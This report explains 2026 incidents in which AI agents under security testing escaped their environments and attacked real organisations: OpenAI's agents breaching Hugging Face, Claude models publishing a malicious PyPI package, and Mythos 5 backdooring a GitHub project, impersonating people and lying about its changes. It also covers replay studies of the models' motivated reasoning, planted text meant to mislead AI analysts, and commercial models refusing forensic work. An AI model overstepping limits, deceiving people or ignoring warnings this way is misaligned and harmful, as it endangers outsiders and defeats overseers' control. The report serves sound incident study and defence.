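While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from their base at Modal. The investigators matched the actions in these logs to records from Hugging Face's servers and sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, according to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes.

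Language-model agents did much of the reading. They put the events in order, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, extracted traces that other companies could search for, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. A person who spent one minute on each action would have needed about 294 hours. After this first pass, the company was still working out on 16 July whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and it published the full timeline on 27 July.

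The stolen data was the hardest part to read because the agents had split it into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. But the agents had left the key in their own logs, and the investigators' model used it to recover the rest. Hugging Face needed these secrets to know which credentials to revoke.

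### How to check a reconstruction made by AI

A model that summarises thousands of events can misread some of them, and the evidence here was confusing. SANS, a security training organisation, describes logs full of the agents' reasoning and of benchmark code that looked like malware.

An attacker can also plant text to mislead the analysing model. Tech Trenches describes malware from 2025 that contained instructions for any AI analyst to report it as harmless. Neither of the two models that the security company Check Point tested followed them. Cloudflare later tested seven models and found that a small amount of deceptive text could mislead them, while very large amounts led some to flag the material as suspicious again.

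The best way to check a model's analysis of an attack is against a record that neither the attacker nor the model produced. Hugging Face's network records, for example, ruled out bulk copying from the internal dataset database that the agents had read.

OpenAI's records cover the same attack from the agents' side, so they provide another check on Hugging Face's timeline. The two accounts broadly agree but differ on some times. Hugging Face reports that the agents were running commands with full control of their base at Modal from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full control to 11:34. The companies may have counted different events, but until someone explains the gap, the times of individual steps are less certain than they look.

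Outsiders have checked parts of this account. The security company HiddenLayer recovered most of the files that the agents had stored in two public repositories. The files can confirm which tools the agents built and some of what they stole, but not the full order of events. The investigators from METR (2026) and Redwood Research, who took no payment from OpenAI, studied the models' behaviour but not how OpenAI handled the incident.

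According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, both companies also used outside forensic specialists and later corrected their published accounts. Hugging Face, for instance, toned down its wording about stolen answer keys.

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the complete traces of the agents' activity. Publishing them would allow the most thorough check, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to do so when Jacobs reported the request in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

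### Commercial models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, commercial models that run on their provider's computers. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and programs, and both models refused a large part of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack program from launching one.

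The team switched to GLM 5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by July, and ran a compressed version of it on Hugging Face's own machines. Running the model there also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders under attack by a frontier model need "wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Wolf has an interest in this conclusion, but the refusals did happen and an open-weight model solved the problem. The company says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises having a capable model tested and ready before an attack.

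The safeguards are also defensible, because a model can't easily verify who is asking. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by presenting their attacks as legitimate security testing. If a model accepted any attack program that a user called evidence, criminals would make the same claim. An open-weight model doesn't solve this problem, because attackers can run the same model without supervision.

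Tech Trenches accepts that open weights rescued Hugging Face but doubts that most companies could do the same. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models, already had the hardware and engineers. One reader of its announcement thought that four small machines would be enough to run GLM 5.2, but Tech Trenches considers connecting the model to a company's logs, alerts and identity systems the larger job. Forrester, a research firm, notes that Hugging Face also had to make decisions about the model's origin and governance during the incident.

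Developers do offer vetted defenders models that refuse less, but a company that applies during an attack may get access too late.

The refusals probably did not prolong the intrusion. Jacobs writes that GLM 5.2 helped contain the breach, but much of the material it analysed came from logs that Hugging Face retrieved while it was already stopping the attack. Refusals are a greater risk to a company with no second model available, because a slow investigation leaves it not knowing which keys to revoke.

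### What Hugging Face repaired, revoked and rebuilt

| What the agents had exploited or taken | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|
| Dataset software that read local files and ran code hidden in settings | Closed both routes |
| Containers that could request their host machine's cloud credentials | Blocked this for all containers |
| One credential with administrator rights on several clusters | Gave each cluster its own credentials |
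| Keys for the VPN, cloud accounts and databases, and keys for signing tokens | Replaced them, even for clusters the agents had not entered directly |
| Compromised machines and core clusters | Rebuilt them from scratch |
| Tokens that worked from anywhere | Added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places |

With one of the signing keys, the agents could issue themselves new tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine. If Hugging Face had revoked only the stolen tokens, the agents could still have made more.

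Replacing more credentials than those known to be affected is sensible when investigators may have missed something. In March, Aqua Security did not fully replace its credentials, which allowed a second attack on Trivy.

### OpenAI's warnings before and after the attack

OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board in Artifactory, the shared package service, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

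On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research network was checking many machines for open connections. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents continued until their activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the known flaw. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

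The agents were back on the internet through a different flaw at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and had a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI had fixed one weakness but still connected dangerous tests to a shared service that could reach the internet. Stopping the test on 27 June might therefore only have delayed the attack, unless OpenAI had also changed that setup. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the service.

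Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own cloud and took full control of one of its machines.

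On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

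Most of OpenAI's failures before the attack came from misinterpreting evidence it already had. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July. They apparently treated the compromise as a security flaw to fix and overlooked what it showed about the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI reports no alerts from 8 to 18 July, when its agents were attacking another company, and its monitoring seems to have raised none. OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents that its staff used for programming, and had paid less attention to research tests.

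OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight. The staff who received the June alert also had good information, and they let the test continue.

### Who is legally responsible?

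Schneier asked why OpenAI should not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He wrote that if the model had come from a Chinese company, there would be an international crisis. One reader argued that the Act would clearly apply if Hugging Face's terms prohibited unauthorised access.

Such a notice would help show that the access was unauthorised, but it would not settle whether there was intent. The June and July warnings strengthen the case for recklessness, but OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet, although it did so badly.

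Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Delangue later chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for the traces and for $100 million worth of computing power for work on new security tools.

The most direct legal response by December 2026 was a civil lawsuit rather than a criminal charge. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Not all of the 80-plus cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

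This approach largely avoids the problem of intent. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed test environment for models it knew were dangerous, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are obvious evidence for the accusation about warning signs. If the intrusion was an outlier, as OpenAI maintains, it would have been harder to foresee.

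California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but it could count them differently. A court order against OpenAI's practices, which the state has also requested, could matter much more. The complaint alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI reportedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened.

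## Other security tests in which AI models attacked real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. It eventually found four in which Claude models had entered real systems belonging to outsiders. On 4 August, AISI reported that an agent in one of its tests had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. All of these models had instructions to attack something, but nobody had told them to attack the organisations and people they targeted.

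### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. This search missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

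All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the security company Irregular, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

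| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
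| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a package missing from a public registry | Published a malicious package under that name | The session timed out |

The first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed required only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services with no login. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case.

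A working way to quit might have prevented some of the damage. Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its broken exercise, but the command to do so did not work. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and offered it a way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target gone.

### The malicious package on PyPI

Mythos 5's exercise was to hack a fictional company. After about 30 actions, it used credentials it had found in the exercise to reach the real internet. It then read a document saying that one of the company's users regularly installed a particular Python package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI, the public registry. The model planned to publish credential-stealing code there under the package's name and wait for the simulated user to install it.

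This was a supply-chain attack that exploited the way installation software accepts whatever package has the requested name. But PyPI is public, so real computers outside the test could install the package too.

The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email services it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried to find money or cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found an email service that PyPI accepted. It had settled on its plan by action 69 and published the package around action 1,400, so it spent roughly 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions trying to get the package online.

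Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its access credentials to the package's code, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Many developer platforms also run strangers' code where it can access working credentials.

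PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session ended.

Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the internet it saw must be simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates securing its connections and the systems' clocks showed 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. When the scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

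Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic published the transcript. The newsletter *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) also reports that an outside researcher identified the package as mlflow-ui.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic argued that the prompts had misled the models by saying there was no internet access. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, its most recent one, had stopped by itself.

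In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also found that they were reckless and tended to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The company admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

The later explanation only partly replaces the earlier one. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The models reached real systems through the open connection, and the September findings concern what they did there.

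### Replaying the runs with different evidence

Anthropic changed its view largely because of resampling experiments. Its researchers took the record of a run up to a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue many times. They could then see whether the change affected what the model did, without relying on the model's own explanation. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the results of the first model's actions.

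| Change to Mythos 5's run | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real, just before it settled on its plan | It said the target might be real in about 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before |
| A line stating outright that the server was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays |
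| A reminder of which systems were in scope, right before its next action | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, as the July explanation held, making it doubt this should have reduced the attacks. Stronger signs that the internet was real greatly increased its stated doubts but had no clear effect on its actions, which seriously weakens that explanation. Telling it outright that the internet was real did reduce the attacks, so the model could respond to the facts when they were unambiguous.

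The reminders show how quickly an instruction can lose its effect. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model in the original run had clearly done so for only 1%. This gap overstates the original model's error, because that model had been told it had no internet access and the copies had not seen what came before. If it was 99% sure at the start that everything was simulated, one sign ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation should have raised its estimate that the internet was real from 1% to only about 9%. But three independent signs of that strength should have raised it to about 91%, and the model saw hundreds of results. They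 weren't fully independent, since a very faithful simulation would produce all of them, but they should still have led the model to check more carefully, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

The internal research model ran such tests but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Its later decision to stop was less reassuring than Anthropic had thought in July. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, there would be a 57% chance that it was still going after 100.

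Opus 4.7 behaved differently because it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged access. It engaged with the company's systems in 69% of replays, and in 67% when there was evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, mostly just reading data, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. A clear statement of what it was allowed to attack would probably have been enough to stop this model.

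These experiments have several limits. Each replay starts partway through a run, so the model may be continuing behaviour already established in the original run. The edited evidence and simulated results may also look artificial. Other models graded most of the answers, and small changes in a question's wording changed Mythos 5's answers. Comparisons between versions of the same run are therefore more reliable than individual percentages.

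Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 sometimes had doubts it didn't express. However, the tools used for this can produce made-up explanations, and the company does not treat the results as decisive.

### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

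The two newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. Three older models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 21% to 27% of runs, although Opus 4.8 did so in 39%. The drop since Mythos 5 therefore looks more like a recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress.

The percentages probably overstate the danger in real use, because the model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that attacks only simulated targets is harmless if it can always tell them from real ones, but Mythos 5 had mistaken real systems on the internet for simulated ones.

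Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but one training decision probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving the practice out a mistake.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models it tested carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. This fits the evidence that OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating, although Anthropic's simulation was much easier than the original attack.

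### METR's investigation has not appeared

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, with an option to extend it. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees. METR had not published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

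METR also tests models, so it could have had similar incidents. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its tests.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, during 122 runs in which AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse classifiers.

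In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. If the two models had been equally prone to such behaviour, there would have been only about a 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten runs. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used its accounts and files.

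In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by the intended methods. It then found that a machine on the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, and it wrongly treated an unrelated project there as part of the exercise, as Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) explains. The agent researched the project's maintainers and proposed a change containing malicious code. It also hid instructions meant to make the maintainers' AI coding assistants run harmful code.

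Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then used an invented identity to discredit Demir and vouch for the code. It also publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while secretly replacing the malicious code with a new version, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. The maintainer still rejected the change. The agent had spent 34 hours on the attempt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

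On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it was human review that stopped the malicious code.

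AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits, which may have encouraged them to look for solutions outside those limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

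### Attacks that continued despite warnings

AISI studied the GitHub attack further in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run from the harness's summary of it, made just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked in every one of these replays, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

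Anthropic's experiments on the same run show that the timing of a warning matters. According to Infobae, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when notes warned it beforehand of harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. This resembles the momentum Anthropic had seen in the PyPI case.

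Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude Code, but a human programmer who uses Claude Code would have the same file. The researchers describe the model's behaviour as "motivated reasoning" because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let it continue.

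Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the model had a hacking exercise with a permitted target, and the researchers measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
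| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better here than in Anthropic's simulation, but Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that somebody was testing their alignment, which may have made them more careful. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

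When they held back, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked.

### Cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google

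In another case involving OpenAI, its models got internet access by mistake during a test run by Irregular and broke into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Almost the same thing happened with Opus 4.7, so the confusion over names was not unique to Claude.

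Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported the Google incidents in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Some commentators suspected that AI companies were staging such incidents to advertise their models or to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected this and blamed poor security in an interview reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The details support his view, since several of the cases began with the same ordinary mistake of leaving an internet connection open.

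There are probably more cases than the known ones, because most were discovered only after a developer or tester searched its own records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says Reuters also reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, hijackings that OpenAI had not disclosed.

### What about models that nobody told to attack?

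A professional security tester's contract lists which systems to attack. Anthropic's prompts contained no such list, and AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. The agents were more like testers who went far beyond their contract than programs that began committing crimes unprompted. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and it considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

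The missing list only partly excuses the models' behaviour, because searching for strangers' cryptocurrency or impersonating programmers to deceive a volunteer can't reasonably be considered part of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 also sometimes attacked after being explicitly told not to, though only in simulations.

The best evidence about other kinds of work comes from another Anthropic simulation, which gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do this, but its chart shows 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that have not been told to attack anything will evidently sometimes try to cross limits when they cannot complete a task within them. But trying to get out of a sandbox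 is a much smaller step than breaking into a company, and none of these experiments shows a model choosing a victim while doing ordinary work.

### Who chose the victims and who stopped the agents

The agents differed in how deliberately they chose their real victims. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the one it had been told to attack. Mythos 5 did not know in advance who would install its PyPI package, but then decided to use the security company's leaked credentials. In AISI's test, it chose the GitHub project, and The Record reports that it decided to attack through the software supply chain without anybody suggesting it.

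The exercises set a goal but not a method, so the agents chose nearly all of their steps. Anthropic doesn't know whether the exercise's designers intended a package attack, so the document about the missing package may have been a deliberate hint. If they did intend one, Mythos 5 used the method they had planned, but outside the exercise.

No one helped when something failed. Mythos 5's long search for a way onto PyPI is one of the clearest examples of an agent recovering from repeated failures, though it shows persistence more than technical skill. On GitHub, Mythos 5 responded to a public accusation by giving a false explanation and adopting a new identity.

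Only the internal research model stopped because it recognised a real victim. The other runs in Anthropic's tests ended when they reached a time limit, used up their token budget or lost access. Infobae reports that the GitHub run in AISI's test also reached its time limit, and that staff shut down the runs still going. Opus 4.6 had decided to stop long before its run ended, but its harness provided no way to do so.

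## What cloud and software platforms can do to stop attacking agents

A company under attack can decide what each credential gives access to, which outside addresses its servers may contact, and which events alert staff, but it cannot change an AI agent's instructions or switch the agent off. Nearly all the available defences are older than AI agents, and each works at particular stages of an intrusion.

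| Defence | Where it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | First access | Rushed updates can break working systems |
| Isolated processing of uploads | First access, privilege escalation | Slower and more expensive processing |
| Build pipelines that give strangers' changes no secrets | Collecting credentials | Maintainers must start some tests by hand |
| Searching for leaked keys and revoking them | First access, lateral movement | Programs that still use a revoked key stop working |
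| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | Privilege escalation, lateral movement | Staff must work out what each program needs |
| Registry checks and publishing without stored keys | Supply-chain attacks | New releases may arrive later |
| Outbound network controls | Remote control, taking data | Somebody must maintain a list of permitted addresses |
| Decoy credentials | Collecting credentials, lateral movement | Very little |

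### How long a credential lasts and what it opens

In the notebook intrusion of May 2026, 63 minutes passed between the first connection and the first request to Amazon's cloud. If each token lasted 15 minutes, an intruder who needed a working token throughout an intrusion of that length would have to renew it four times. Each renewal would require continued access to whatever issues the tokens and would leave another entry in the logs.

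In the real case, the notebook session had ended 48 minutes before the intruder first used the stolen keys. Keys that lasted 15 minutes would have expired by then, and the intruder would have had to go back to the notebook for new ones.

A theft that takes two minutes, about as long as Zealot reportedly needed in Unit 42's experiment, can still finish before a 15-minute token expires. If the thief gets the token at a random moment in its lifetime, the chance that at least two minutes remain is about 87%. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes only lowers this to 60%. Programs would then have to renew their tokens three times as often, and a fault in the service that issues tokens would stop those programs sooner.

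Narrow permissions limit the damage however fast the attacker is. An attacker who steals a token that can read only one secret gets that secret, rather than the whole store in the same two minutes. Google Cloud therefore recommends regular audits to remove excessive permissions. Finding out which permissions each program needs is hard, because one that looks unused may be essential once a year, when somebody restores a backup. Checking permissions one at a time is also not enough, since Zealot reached its data by combining several that looked harmless.

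Companies that run their own AI agents have the same problem with those agents' credentials. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credential. The company can then revoke one agent's access without stopping the others, and its logs show which agent did what.

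### Finding leaked keys before an agent does

Secret scanners search source code, logs and public files for text formatted like a known kind of key. They are most useful when the service that issued an exposed key cancels it automatically, without waiting for the owner to read an email. This might have protected the 14 Hugging Face users whose working tokens OpenAI's test agents found in a public dataset.

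Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that security chiefs at an emergency meeting in November described leaked keys in public code as one of the ways attackers got in. Fastly sells web security and gives no count, but the claim fits the other cases.

Scanners may miss a password that an agent would recognise, because passwords have no fixed format. Scanning public files also doesn't help with keys that leaked privately, such as the Amazon keys that probably leaked in 2022.

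Automatically revoking a key can take down a working service, which is one reason companies hesitate to do it. Companies also sometimes revoke the wrong key, as Cline did in February. Testing whether the old key still works is a better check than looking at a management page.

### Running strangers' code safely

A platform that processes uploads can open each file in a temporary environment with no credentials and no route to the internal network, then delete the environment. An attacker who takes control of the environment through a malicious file will find little to steal. Starting a new environment for each file takes time and computing power, and the total is significant for a site that handles files all day.

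The Hugging Face intrusion shows why keeping unneeded credentials off servers matters more than blocking any one method of attack. Elastic, a security company that analysed the public accounts, notes that the agents first tried to make a dataset fetch credentials from the cloud's metadata service, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. They then used a dataset to read files on the server itself and found production credentials there, which a file-processing program didn't need.

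Build pipelines need the same separation. A job that tests a stranger's change should have no secrets and no permission to alter the project, and a job that has either should never run the stranger's code. Datadog's limits on its automated jobs largely contained hackerbot-claw's attack, even though the agent's code ran. The two kinds of job must not share temporary files either, because an attacker could use shared files to get from Cline's issue-sorting assistant to its release job. With this separation, tests that need real credentials have to wait until a maintainer has read the change.

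Package registries can remove the need for a stored publishing key by recognising a project's build pipeline and giving it a token that works for a few minutes. A project that publishes only this way has no long-lived token that its maintainers could forget about. But anyone who controls the pipeline can still publish. The intruders in the QUIETVAULT case similarly obtained cloud tokens through a link that needed no permanent key.

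Registries also check packages for malicious code. PyPI took down Claude Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Companies can protect themselves by waiting a few days before installing any new version, with an exception for urgent security fixes. A one-day wait would have avoided the tampered version of Cline, which was available for about eight hours. Waiting would not have helped with Trivy, where the attacker moved the labels of old versions to malicious code. A pipeline is safe from this attack if it identifies a component by a fingerprint of its contents, which changes whenever the code does.

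### Controlling outbound traffic

Outbound network controls make it harder for an intruder to send commands to a captured machine or get data out of it. A list of forbidden addresses does little against agents. Elastic reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case ran their remote control through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, and kept moving it. A list of permitted addresses is much stronger, and it is practical for servers that process files, because they need to contact only a few others. Programmers' computers are harder to restrict because programmers download software from all over the internet.

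Even a strict list of allowed outbound connections has limits. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a package service they were allowed to use. The first secrets left Hugging Face's production server through its normal dataset preview, so no rule about outbound connections would have stopped that leak.

### How fast is fast patching?

Attackers now exploit some flaws within hours of publication. They exploited the marimo flaw in less than ten hours. In another case, Google Cloud saw attackers install cryptocurrency-mining software about 48 hours after disclosure. Most organisations take far longer to fix flaws. According to Verizon figures cited in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from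 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants federal agencies to fix a few flaws much faster and let the rest wait. In June, CISA (2026) told them to rank each flaw by four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they fully automate the attack?
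- Would it give them control of the system?

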